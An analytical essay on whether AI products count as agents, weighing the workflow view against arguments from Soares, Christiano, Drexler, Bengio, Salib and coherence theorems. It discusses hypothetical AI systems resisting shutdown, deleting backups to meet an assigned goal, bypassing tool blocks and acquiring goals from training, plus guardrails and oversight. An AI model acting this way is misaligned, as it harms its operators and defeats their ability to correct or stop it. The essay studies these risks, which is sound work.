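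Other researchers define agency less strictly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) asks whether a system can generate actions, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt. A thermostat fails because the physics of heating is built into its design and it has no model of outcomes itself. The coding agent plausibly meets all three conditions within a session. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that agency begins when a system organises its actions around an aim, and that even waiting or asking for clarification can be highly agentic. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and finds that contemporary ones combine all three properties. Xing and colleagues had denied something close to this four months earlier.

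These researchers disagree about what a system must have to be called an agent, but I doubt they disagree much about how the products work. Someone who wants to know what a product will do learns more from which of those conditions it meets than from whether it counts as an agent.

### Facades and instabilities

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves. They call these systems *agential*, and at present only living things qualify. Agentic systems only appear to show autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and Gardner and Baulin call this appearance an "agentic facade". They argue that a language model is actually multiplying matrices, and that words like "belief" and "goal" are people's interpretation of the arithmetic.

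The point about arithmetic would also show that people have no goals, since a description of a brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't mention goals either. Self-production doesn't matter for most questions about risk, because a program can pursue an outcome without being able to repair its own hardware. But Gardner and Baulin also relay a more useful criticism, that language-model systems have no goal-directedness "independent of the prompts they receive". In other words, all their goals are assigned, and experimenters can check whether that is true.

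*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) takes an even more deflationary view, defining agentic AI as a way of delivering software to businesses. Splitting a job among several "agents" is much like breaking a long program into subroutines, and it creates no new motivation or goal. The paper adds that once a company can properly test whether its system works, it can often replace the language model with something simpler and easier to interpret. A successful replacement is good evidence for the workflow view, because it shows that the system's performance didn't depend on a goal hidden in the language model. Such a replacement is much less plausible for an agent that has to repair unfamiliar code.

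Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, ask whether there is a stable thing to call an agent. They set four preconditions for agency. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a run (continuity) and from one run to another (persistence), and its descriptions, aims and actions must not contradict each other (consistency). These conditions aren't sufficient for agency, but failing them would put a system's agency in doubt.

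Perrier and Bennett argue that language models make all four hard to meet, for reasons that scaffolding doesn't remove. Besides being stateless, the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Small changes in wording can greatly alter its behaviour, as when a user finds a phrasing that gets past its safeguards. It also receives everything as text, so it works from a description of the world that may be ambiguous or incomplete. In the simplest case, where a model is called once with no memory or tools, they see no clear way to separate the agent from the model, the prompt or the situation the text describes.

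These are good reasons not to assume that a product will keep its aims, but they don't show that it has none. Two runs of the auth.ts job might use different words and read the files in a different order, yet both end with passing tests. To tell whether a system steers toward an outcome, we therefore have to compare the results of its runs. A stateless model also keeps what it learned in training, because every call uses the same parameters.

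### Where the agent ends

All of these arguments depend on whether the agent is the model or the model with its scaffold. *Work Agents* (2026) counts both as the agent but excludes the task, including its objective, permissions and conditions for completion. Under this definition, the saved conversation and the compaction rule are parts of the agent, so it has a state that lasts from call to call and more of its self-regulation is internal. If the agent is the model alone, it has no such state and less of its self-regulation is internal, even though the product behaves the same way.

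A 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, pointed out that a calculator is a tool, but a larger system that contains one may steer toward an outcome. For example, a firm trying to drive a competitor out of business might use a calculator to set its prices. Examining the calculator wouldn't reveal the firm's aim, but the competitor would still be at risk. Similarly, showing that a language model has no aims wouldn't show that the product built around it has none.

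According to *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the features that make an agent effective may be tangled together, as they seem to be in people, but a designer could also keep them separate and connect them with scaffolding. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents in much this way. The model predicts text, the software around it turns the text into actions, and the combination produces goal-oriented behaviour.

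Xing and colleagues could answer that "internal" should mean learned by the system, wherever one draws the system's boundary. An engineer wrote the compaction rule, and it won't improve with use. This difference is real and supports their claim that agentic systems suit prescribed tasks while only agentive ones could cope with the open world. But that claim is about competence, and a system that fails at unfamiliar tasks might still do damage while performing familiar ones.

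When assessing risk, it seems best to choose the boundary to fit the question. If a product has a goal of its own, the goal is in the model, but the product's ability to act on it depends on its permissions and the tools in its scaffold. A model that is harmless with permission only to read files could be dangerous with permission to delete them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly separates the model's competence, its integration with the harness, and the authority that a deployment grants.

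### Goals that come from outside

Even if the workflow view is right and these products pursue only assigned goals, they could still do harm. For example, an agent told to halve a company's storage bill might delete the backups. Several of the incidents of 2026 also began with assigned tasks. Kahl thinks it dangerous to attribute agency to systems that don't set their own standards, but accepts that such systems may optimise effectively for standards set by others.

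Instrumental convergence also doesn't depend on where a goal came from. If staying switched on would help a system halve the bill, it helps whether the goal came from training or from a manager. How long the goal lasts does matter, because a system whose goal expires in an hour has little reason to gather resources for next year.

A better defense of the workflow view is that people can withdraw a goal they supplied. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lends this some support, because it says the split between model and runtime makes governance modular. An operator can change the instructions or permissions without retraining the model.

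In the storage example, the operator could withdraw the goal by typing a new instruction or by stopping the loop. A new instruction works if the model receives it and follows it instead of the old one. Stopping the loop doesn't need the model's cooperation, but the operator has to control the machine that runs the loop, and the agent must not have started other programs or subagents that keep running after it stops. Both methods require somebody to notice the problem in time, and neither restores a deleted backup. The reply is therefore strong for short, supervised jobs with reversible effects, but much weaker for the hours of unattended work that sellers advertise.

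The reply also assumes that only the right people can change the goal. If small changes in text can redirect a model, as Perrier and Bennett argue, an attacker who gets text into the conversation may be able to change the goal too. The reply also doesn't apply to tendencies that the model acquired in training. An operator can end a session in which such a tendency appears, but the next session will start with the same model.

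The GIC would lose some of this protection. Xing and colleagues say that agentive systems would remain under human oversight, and discuss how to audit and control them. But an operator couldn't remove an internal goal by deleting a sentence from a prompt, and a system that keeps updating its own parameters may no longer match the version that passed its safety tests.

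## The view that skill at long tasks brings goal pursuit with it

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI catastrophe, argued in 2023 that competence is harder to separate from goals than the workflow view implies. On that view, a product can become much more competent while people still supply its goals. Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much and asked when those who had expected dangerous agents would change their minds.

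### Soares's argument

Language models in 2023 were poor at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. They also did little that looked like wanting. Soares claimed that these are more or less the same fact. In outline:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifted to a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach the one it started with. To succeed reliably, it has to return to its target each time.
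3. A system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, and despite many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense.
4. So as systems get better at long tasks, they will act more as though they want things.

Line 3 defines wanting without reference to feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out the oranges somebody had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and Soares thought a chess program already had a little of it, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

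The definition also excludes the light switch, which doesn't overcome anything. If somebody cuts the wire, it does not find another route.

Line 2 needs more defence, since a system might plan the whole task in advance and then need no target to return to. Soares had answered this objection elsewhere, using the example of biological research. A complete advance plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment. Some results would also force the researcher to rethink the subject, so the planner would have to do that rethinking for thousands of results that never occur. Keeping a reasoner running to think about the results that do occur takes far less work. This is a good argument that long tasks need continuing thought, but it doesn't show that whatever does the thinking must itself have the target.

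Soares separately claimed that even if a system has to want something to do well, it need not want what it was trained for. He admitted giving even less argument for this claim. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the people it produced wanted good food, warmth and admiring friends. Those wants led to children fairly reliably until contraception let people satisfy them without having any.

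He expected an AI's wants to be a similar mix of things that had correlated with success in training. Its makers might discover this only after the system had become very good at getting around obstacles, and their attempt to switch it off would be another obstacle. The argument in lines 1 to 4 covers both assigned goals and the model's own goals. The separate claim covers only goals the model acquired in training, and the alarming part of the story mostly depends on that claim.

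Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, restated the view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, building AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" will tend to cause them to want things. This version still defines wanting by behaviour, but it is more cautious than the 2023 version, in which Soares said that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

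*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats the thermostat as a first step toward full steering. A thermostat doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps responding to that reading without detecting the fault.

The second part of the book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that training gave Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem, and never to waste a scarce resource. These habits would help with almost any task. A prompt sets the task for one session, but training could reinforce the same habits across all sessions, so they might persist when the prompt changes. In that case, training for skill would also have given the model goals of its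 own. This mechanism is plausible, but a story can't show that training real models works this way.

Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) calls the chapter's argument subtle and asks whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Under a behavioural definition, doing so makes sense when it helps predict how the system will respond to obstacles.

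### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in a behavioural sense. But he objected that Soares had overstated the link between such wanting and skill at long tasks, and that the wanting Soares described was not the kind the risk arguments require.

A system that is very good at answering the question "Which action would get the most X?" may or may not want X. One way to find out is to ask it which action would get the most Y. If it still steers toward X, it has some attachment to X. If it answers equally well about Y, its skill is in working out which actions lead to which results. The coding agent that fixed auth.ts would presumably have worked just as hard on a different file if the programmer had named one.

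Christiano pointed out that language-model agents already returned to their targets after setbacks in 2023, and that nobody in the debate denied it. But anyone could change what such an agent "wanted" by giving it another prompt. The risk arguments depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, and unable to discover it by testing. He therefore accused Soares's side of combining two claims:

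1. If a system achieves a long task, it wanted to achieve that task.
2. If an AI wants something, it will undermine the tests and safety measures that people apply to it.

Line 1 is true by definition if "wanting" means only steering past obstacles. Line 2 is plausible if "wanting" means having a goal that survives people's attempts to replace it. Christiano said that most of the argument's force came from equivocating between these two definitions.

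The charge is fair but limited, and line 2 needs a separate argument. But before anyone replaces an agent's assigned goal, the agent may get around a safety check that blocks its work.

Christiano also complained that the theory made no clear predictions. AI systems were getting better at longer tasks, he argued, so if they still showed no troubling wants, Soares should already have changed his mind a little. Christiano asked for a task that AI could not do before it became "want-y". He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had made research ten times faster.

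Another participant answered with a test Soares had once proposed, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it invents the indirect ways of specifying human values that researchers came up with later. This would be a demanding test of original thought, but not much of a test of whether a model holds to a target. Soares's own example, foreshadowing, isn't much better. Christiano observed that a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and then put in the hints. None of those steps looks hard or obviously requires wanting anything.

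Christiano thought dangerous wants might instead come from the way developers reward a model in training for doing well. He thought a system that earns high reward across a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward itself. Or it may want something that has consistently accompanied reward, or something that getting reward helped it achieve. Christiano considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim, and he expected the tendency to grow with general competence, whatever the length of the tasks.

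If his theory is correct, a model could acquire a goal of its own from millions of jobs as short as the one in auth.ts, so limiting today's agents to short tasks would do little to prevent it. The theory also resembles the account of Sable, since in both the goals that last are the ones that proved useful across many tasks.

### Wanting and control as separate questions

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares, saying he would first establish whether systems skilled at long tasks also want things, and only then argue about whether people can see and control what they want. Defining "want" to include being uncontrollable would settle the second question by definition. He held that a language model with a suitable prompt and scaffold already wants things to some degree. He agreed that the situation is fairly safe if the model wants whatever the prompt asks for and people can read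 its reasoning.

Christiano replied that in that case he would rather read a simpler piece that showed language-model agents achieving goals and warned that more competent ones would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he had been giving people. The two seem to have agreed about the agents of 2023 and disagreed mainly about whether Soares's argument added anything.

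Kokotajlo was right to separate the questions, but doing so makes the thesis that long tasks bring wanting much less alarming. The thesis is then true of any reliable coding agent, and we can't conclude anything about safety from it until someone has shown what happens when a person tries to change the agent's goal.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, explained why control had seemed feasible in 2023. People wrote the prompts and scaffolds that turned language models into agents, and understood why these worked. They could also read an agent's intermediate goals in the text of its reasoning. So the combined system could achieve a distant result without any hidden aim in the model itself, which nobody understood very well.

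He also described a way to train an AI for a six-month objective without rewarding it for the final result. A person reviews an hour of the AI's work at a time and rates each action by how likely it seems to help. The AI might then learn to pursue a good rating for the current hour, and not any outcome in month six. Greenblatt compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager thinks about the long run. Human reviewers would miss some good strategies, and he said it was unclear how much this would reduce performance.

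He said his reassurance would fail if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for how they turn out, and if most of an agent's power came from that training rather than from imitating people or from engineering that people understood. The agent's goals might then not stay visible and replaceable. Developers have moved in that direction since 2023 by training models to check their own work and recover from errors. This doesn't show that the models have acquired goals of their own, but nobody can rule such goals out any more by pointing to a scaffold that people wrote and understand.

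Another objection in the same discussion was that being able to pursue goals is different from having one. A person can take up almost any project for an afternoon without devoting their whole life to a single objective. Likewise, an AI assistant might search hard for ways to do what a user asks, but use that search as a routine when needed, without any larger plan.

Soares's defenders answered a version of this objection. They said that someone who works out how to destroy the world in order to answer a question doesn't want to destroy the world, but does want to answer the question or get something by answering it. For them, the issue was whether a system could do hard and varied work without wanting anything at all. An assistant could want only to obey, which might be harmless. The objection therefore shows that a system skilled at pursuing goals needn't have a dangerous goal, but it doesn't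 show that such a system could have no goal at all.

A chess program is a better counterexample. It plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop an opponent who turns the board over or swaps two pieces. Either the program doesn't want to win, which means a system can plan well without wanting anything, or it does, in which case wanting in this sense is a poor guide to how a system behaves outside its task.

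Soares could reply that his claim concerned a large world that the system can't fully observe, while a chess program's world is only 64 squares. That seems right, and the coding agent falls somewhere in between. Its task may involve only one file, but its tools can reach the rest of the computer. It also receives a rejection message when somebody blocks one of those tools, whereas a chess program gets no input showing that the board has been overturned.

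Even a system that strongly wants to finish its task may want other things too. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out in a later review that an AI could want a distant result and also want to act with integrity, as people often do, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Such an agent would work around a missing file but would not try to bypass a block on a tool. Neither Soares nor Christiano settled whether developers can reliably train that combination.

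### A prediction for December 2025

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner responded to Soares with the sort of prediction Christiano had asked for. Turner predicted that AIs could do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without goal-directedness that carries over from one situation to another. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that explicitly prompt for it, for instance by having a model write a plan, criticise it, carry it out and review the result.

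Turner then made this more precise. He gave a 70 percent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AIs would be able to write novels that beat a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore in at least half of comparisons. The judges would be people who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70 percent of the time on similar tasks. He gave an 85 percent chance that, if this happened, AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 60 percent chance that tool-like AIs could write such novels by that date.

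The date has passed, but the prediction is hard to score. Settling the part about novels would take a blind comparison of whole books, and the closest evidence from 2025 concerns much shorter work. Lawrence (2025), himself a novelist, called it "a huge shock" that AI fiction had scored higher in one test than stories by authors he admired. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* accepts that AI can apparently beat professionals at flash fiction (very short stories), at least with undiscerning readers. It adds that the professionals' stories were mostly very bad, and that flash fiction takes quite different skills from a novel. A writer of a one-page story doesn't have to keep a plot together for 300 pages, so these results don't show who would win Turner's contest.

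The "tool-like" part was harder to judge, because nobody had agreed on how to measure it. Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define it in a way Soares would accept. One commenter objected that this was the thing in dispute, and another said that defining it would take several scientific advances. Turner thought a rougher method would do for a bet. The two sides could ask a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and leave the bet unresolved unless the answer was obvious.

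A third commenter defined a system as tool-like if, roughly, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to include powerful optimisation that resists correction. A calculator fits this definition because what it does depends on which keys someone presses. The commenter thought that most language models trained only to predict text would fit it too, but that systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare and distant rewards would not.

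Soares's argument is about tasks where the world can obstruct a plan, as a failed experiment or a locked account obstructs a researcher's. Nothing obstructs a novelist's plot in this way, so even a clear result on novels would have settled little between Soares and Turner. A tool-like system that wrote a fine novel would be only weak evidence against Soares's argument. Long tasks with real obstacles would provide better evidence, especially if somebody changed the assigned goal halfway through and checked whether the system switched to the new one.

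Turner also predicted that by the same date someone would have offered a new defence of MIRI's views, and that a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds. The book came out in September 2025, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether its third chapter is a new defence or a restatement of the old one.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A different argument for a similar conclusion is that developers may build agents because agents are worth more, even if they could build very capable systems that only advise. This argument does not depend on the claim that skill requires wanting.

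The debate goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the organisation that later became MIRI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it. The driver can ignore the route or ask for another, and the software makes no attempt to get the car there. Karnofsky suggested that a far more intelligent system could work the same way, calculating which action would best achieve some result and explaining this to a person, who would then decide.

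Chatbots that suggest code are tools in Karnofsky's sense. A programmer fixing auth.ts with one would have pasted in the error messages, read the suggested correction, copied it into the file and run the tests again. The coding agent does all of this without them. One company can therefore sell both tools and agents, and sometimes a single product can be either, depending on its settings. A customer who chooses the agent gives up a person's decision before each action. That decision matters less if the person approves everything without reading it, or can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

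The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools face pressure to become agents. Gwern argued that a company that lets its software act will often beat a competitor that has a person approve each step, because that person is slow and expensive. Gwern also argued that a system that can choose its own actions will learn faster than one that waits for people, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations are worth running and which experiments to try. An agent would then be better than a tool even at giving advice, which is the tool's job.

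The history of coding products fits the economic argument well. Companies first sold software that suggests code changes, then software that carries them out, and customers pay for the time it saves. The argument from intelligence also has some merit, since an agent that can run the tests can check whether its guess was right.

But this history confirms pressure toward agents only in the product sense. Customers pay for a system that keeps working on the goal they assigned. They have no use for one that keeps pursuing a goal after they withdraw it, and would probably pay to avoid it. Market pressure could still produce such a system by accident, if the training that makes agents persistent also gives them goals of their own. So the economic argument explains why companies keep making agents more persistent, but it takes Soares's or Christiano's theory of training to explain why that would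 be dangerous.

### Services instead of a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed the assumption that advanced AI would be one unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people had first imagined advanced AI by extrapolating from human thought because the AI of the time was rudimentary. He thought forecasts should now start from the many capable systems that existed. A long report followed in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarizes its approach as asking what would happen if future AI were much like current AI, only better. A superintelligent Google Translate could handle hundreds of languages and translate puns easily, but it would still be a translation app.

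Drexler proposed getting broad abilities by combining many narrower components. As Bayesian Investor explains the proposal, ordinary software engineering gives each component a goal limited to a specific output, and nobody needs to add goals about large parts of the world. The combined system doesn't have to develop broader goals either. On this view, competence doesn't require scale, in Ngo's sense of responding to distant effects.

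Today's products partly fit this picture. Individual sessions often have narrow goals, and a coding agent may split a job among subagents that each return one result. But the components usually run on a general model that can translate a letter, fix a broken login and answer a customer's complaint, and the subagents may be copies of the same model. Dividing the work into services therefore wouldn't remove a goal that training had given the model.

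Drexler returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, where he argues that people wrongly expect AI to resemble animals. Animals evolved through an unbroken chain of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation came before everything else. Developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for their performance on tasks, and no whole system has to survive.

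This weakens one of Soares's supporting arguments, that evolution gave people goals they keep pursuing through setbacks. It is a good reason not to expect a basic survival instinct in a language model. But it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because a system may keep itself running in order to finish a task, without any instinct to do so. And if developers select for good performance on long tasks full of obstacles, that selection may favour the persistence Soares described.

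### Capable AI without agency

Some researchers accept that agents are dangerous and propose building AI that is not an agent. In February 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system is meant to understand the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so each answer is a probability that reflects all the theories still being considered.

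Bengio and colleagues contrast this with training a model to imitate people or to please them, as developers do with language models. Training a system to please people rewards it for saying what they approve of. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true and to have no goals for what its users do with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could speed up scientific research and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

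No agent on sale today is a Scientist AI, but the guardrail would fit into the existing loop. When the model asks to run a command, the scaffold could send the request to the guardrail first and return a rejection if the estimated risk is too high. The guardrail would have to judge even the cleverest actions the agent could devise, including harmful ones that look harmless. It would also add time and expense to every step, although a company might accept this if it made unattended agents safe enough to sell. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is compatible with the economic pressure that Gwern described, whereas using it to replace agents would mean resisting that pressure.

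The replacement also faces the difficulty Christiano raised about questions and actions. Suppose somebody asks a good predictor which action would most probably lead to some result, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The predictor and the loop together would then be an agent in the product sense. The predictor still wouldn't have a goal of its own, and people could still change the question. But a non-agentic model would stay non-agentic in use only until somebody connected it to tools and put it in a loop, as companies did with language models.

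## The view that language models do not fit the classical picture

The classical writers on AI risk worked before large language models existed. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, building on work from a time when the most advanced machine learning was used for tasks like ranking search results. Today's agents run on models that learned largely by imitating human writing. If imitation gives a model roughly human aims, a very capable agent in the product sense might have little in common with the systems those writers feared.

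In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), law professor Peter Salib and his co-author reject much of the classical picture but do not conclude that AI is safe.

### Imitation and human-like aims

Salib and his co-author trace the classical arguments to two premises, instrumental convergence and orthogonality. Orthogonality is the claim that a system's intelligence and the goodness of its goals can vary independently. On a minimal reading, this implies only that developers should work on both. The arguments for catastrophe usually rely on a stronger assumption, that a powerful AI's final goal can be treated as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival.

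Bostrom's best-known example shows how even a modest goal could end badly. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make exactly one million paperclips, and it does. But it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking, and eventually it turns the solar system into counting equipment. The AI does this without malfunctioning, because it is a maximiser and always prefers a slightly higher chance of having met the goal to anything else it could do.

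Language models seem to fit neither premise. A system that gets its intelligence by imitating people should pick up something like their goals along with their reasoning. Salib and his co-author think this has happened, because models show vaguely human-like goals in conversation. They add that the classical arguments would have led us to expect more maximising as reasoning improved, yet they see no sign that models, now excellent reasoners, maximise anything.

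They are right that training does not draw goals at random, since any method of training favours some goals over others. They more or less accept that this does not affect the minimal reading of orthogonality. "Human-like" is also a broad category, because a great deal of human writing is by or about liars, hoarders and tyrants.

The point about maximising is weaker. An agent that fetches paperclips for a user has a small task and a session that ends, so it would probably leave the solar system alone whatever its goals were. Salib and his co-author say that the mildness of current models "seems to refute" the concerns about instrumental convergence, which goes too far. As Ngo stressed, the thesis implies danger only from systems with far-reaching goals, so a model without them isn't a counterexample. (They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds logical gaps in the thesis itself.)

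Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI would not necessarily build a more powerful version of itself, because it couldn't be sure that the new system would share its goals. Human developers face the same problem now. The argument applies only to systems with goals of their own. A model that pursues whatever goal someone assigns it has no such goals to protect, and would presumably help build its successor if asked.

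### Rivals that are not maximisers

Salib and his co-author's main doubt about their own picture concerns reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1 begin as ordinary language models. Developers then add a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning when they reach the right answer in subjects where a computer can check it, such as mathematics. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a similar way and found strategies that people sometimes can't understand. The second phase may therefore pull a model away from the human-like aims it got from the first.

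The effect of this training depends on how much of the model's behaviour it shapes. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses it as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. If the layer is thin, imitation still produces most of the model's behaviour, and Salib and his co-author's description holds for now. Developers have an incentive to thicken the layer, because customers want agents that get results.

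Even a model that kept its human-like aims could be dangerous, since humans rob and invade one another. AI Frontiers contributors attribute this partly to competition for scarce resources, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate and to attack, and chooses based on what it expects the other to do. They expect humanity and advanced AI to face the same situation. Their main remedy is to give sufficiently capable AI systems the legal right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that peaceful dealings are more beneficial than force.

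This kind of risk requires a rival with lasting goals, but unlike the paperclip story, it doesn't require one that maximises anything. A contract restrains a party only if that party will still care later about what it could lose, and the coding agent that fixed auth.ts has no stake in anything after its session. So Salib and his co-author are describing agents in the risk sense, with mixed and moderate motives like ours. People who hold the workflow view could reasonably reply that nobody has shown that today's products have such motives.

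### The money pump

The expectation that better reasoners would be maximisers came from decision theory. If the theory supports it, current models might not stay mild. A model that imitates people will inherit some of their inconsistency, but a clever enough system might resolve its mixed motives into one consistent goal and then pursue it without limit.

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with an example about pizza toppings. Nobody is wrong to prefer pineapple to onions, but circular preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit to swap for the item it prefers. If it starts with A and 10 units, it will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending with A and 7 units.

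1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts and has C and 9 units.
2. The trader offers B for C and 1 unit. The agent accepts and has B and 8 units.
3. The trader offers A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts and has A and 7 units.

The agent now has what it started with, but 3 units less money. It preferred what it got in each swap to what it gave up, and it will keep making the same swaps until its money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of numbers could represent the agent's preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

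Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this one:

1. Unless an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser, it can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not let that happen.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser.
4. Expected utility maximisers pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

If all four lines were true, intelligence alone would make a system an agent in the risk sense, whatever text its developers had trained it on.

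### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to line 4. A history is everything that happens from beginning to end, and h* is the history that actually occurs. We can define a utility function U so that U(h*) = 1 and U(h) = 0 for every other history h. Whatever the system did, it maximised U, just as the light switch did.

The construction works even for the victim of the money pump. If the utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent makes exactly those three swaps and 0 to all others, the agent has maximized its utility. This can be a sensible way to describe an apparent loss. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend a few days in Paris and didn't care only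 about where they ended up.

Shah gives the example of a robot that lies on the ground and twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Its behaviour maximises some utility function, but it won't gather resources or prevent anyone from switching it off. Something can therefore be a maximiser mathematically without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense, so line 4 doesn't follow.

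Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of the theory then doesn't apply, because it deals with gambles. Almost the only requirement left is that an AI which picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. It would be very strange if we could infer from this that the AI will take over the world.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to recover a connection is to restrict what the agent can value. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, each state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. Suppose an agent could end in either X or Y from each of two starting points, and it goes to X from the first and Y from the second. We can call this agent a maximiser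 only if we say it values X and Y equally, because the first choice requires X to be worth at least as much as Y and the second requires the reverse.

With that restriction, coherence is a substantive requirement and comes close to the risk sense of "agent". But the restriction assumes that the system's preferences depend only on outcomes, which is much of what the coherence argument was meant to prove.

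For Byrnes, the central question is whether an AI will care about outcomes. He argues that someone has to show this first, and only then does it follow that a very competent AI will behave in the ways that instrumental convergence describes. He imagines a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about ending up with the most play money and only want the prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who did care about the money could easily profit at their expense, and the theory of rational trading would describe the class badly.

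Another participant answered that the jokers would soon run out of money, leaving only the players who trade coherently. That is a fair point about markets, where losing traders drop out. It applies to AI only if something in an AI's development similarly removes incoherent systems.

Shah thinks developers probably will build goal-directed systems. He denies only that a theorem about rationality shows this, so the case for expecting such systems has to come from facts about training, markets and what people want to buy.

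### Whether the theorems exist

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) reviews the results that people cite for line 1 and finds that none of them supports it.

The most famous is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are options with probabilities attached. By the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

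- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after somebody mixes both with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

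The theorem is not about losing money or being exploited. Other results do concern sure losses, but the Dutch book arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. The remaining option is money pumps, which are arguments for the axioms and, unlike theorems, rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent will behave.

Thornley thinks completeness is the assumption that fails. Somebody might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because they have a preferential gap, where neither option is better to them but the two aren't equally good. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so it can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

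A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it trades the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it makes that trade too and ends up with the egg it started with, minus a dollar. But its preferences didn't require the second trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg, it then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent with transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against a preference, provided it can foresee the trades and reason backwards from them.

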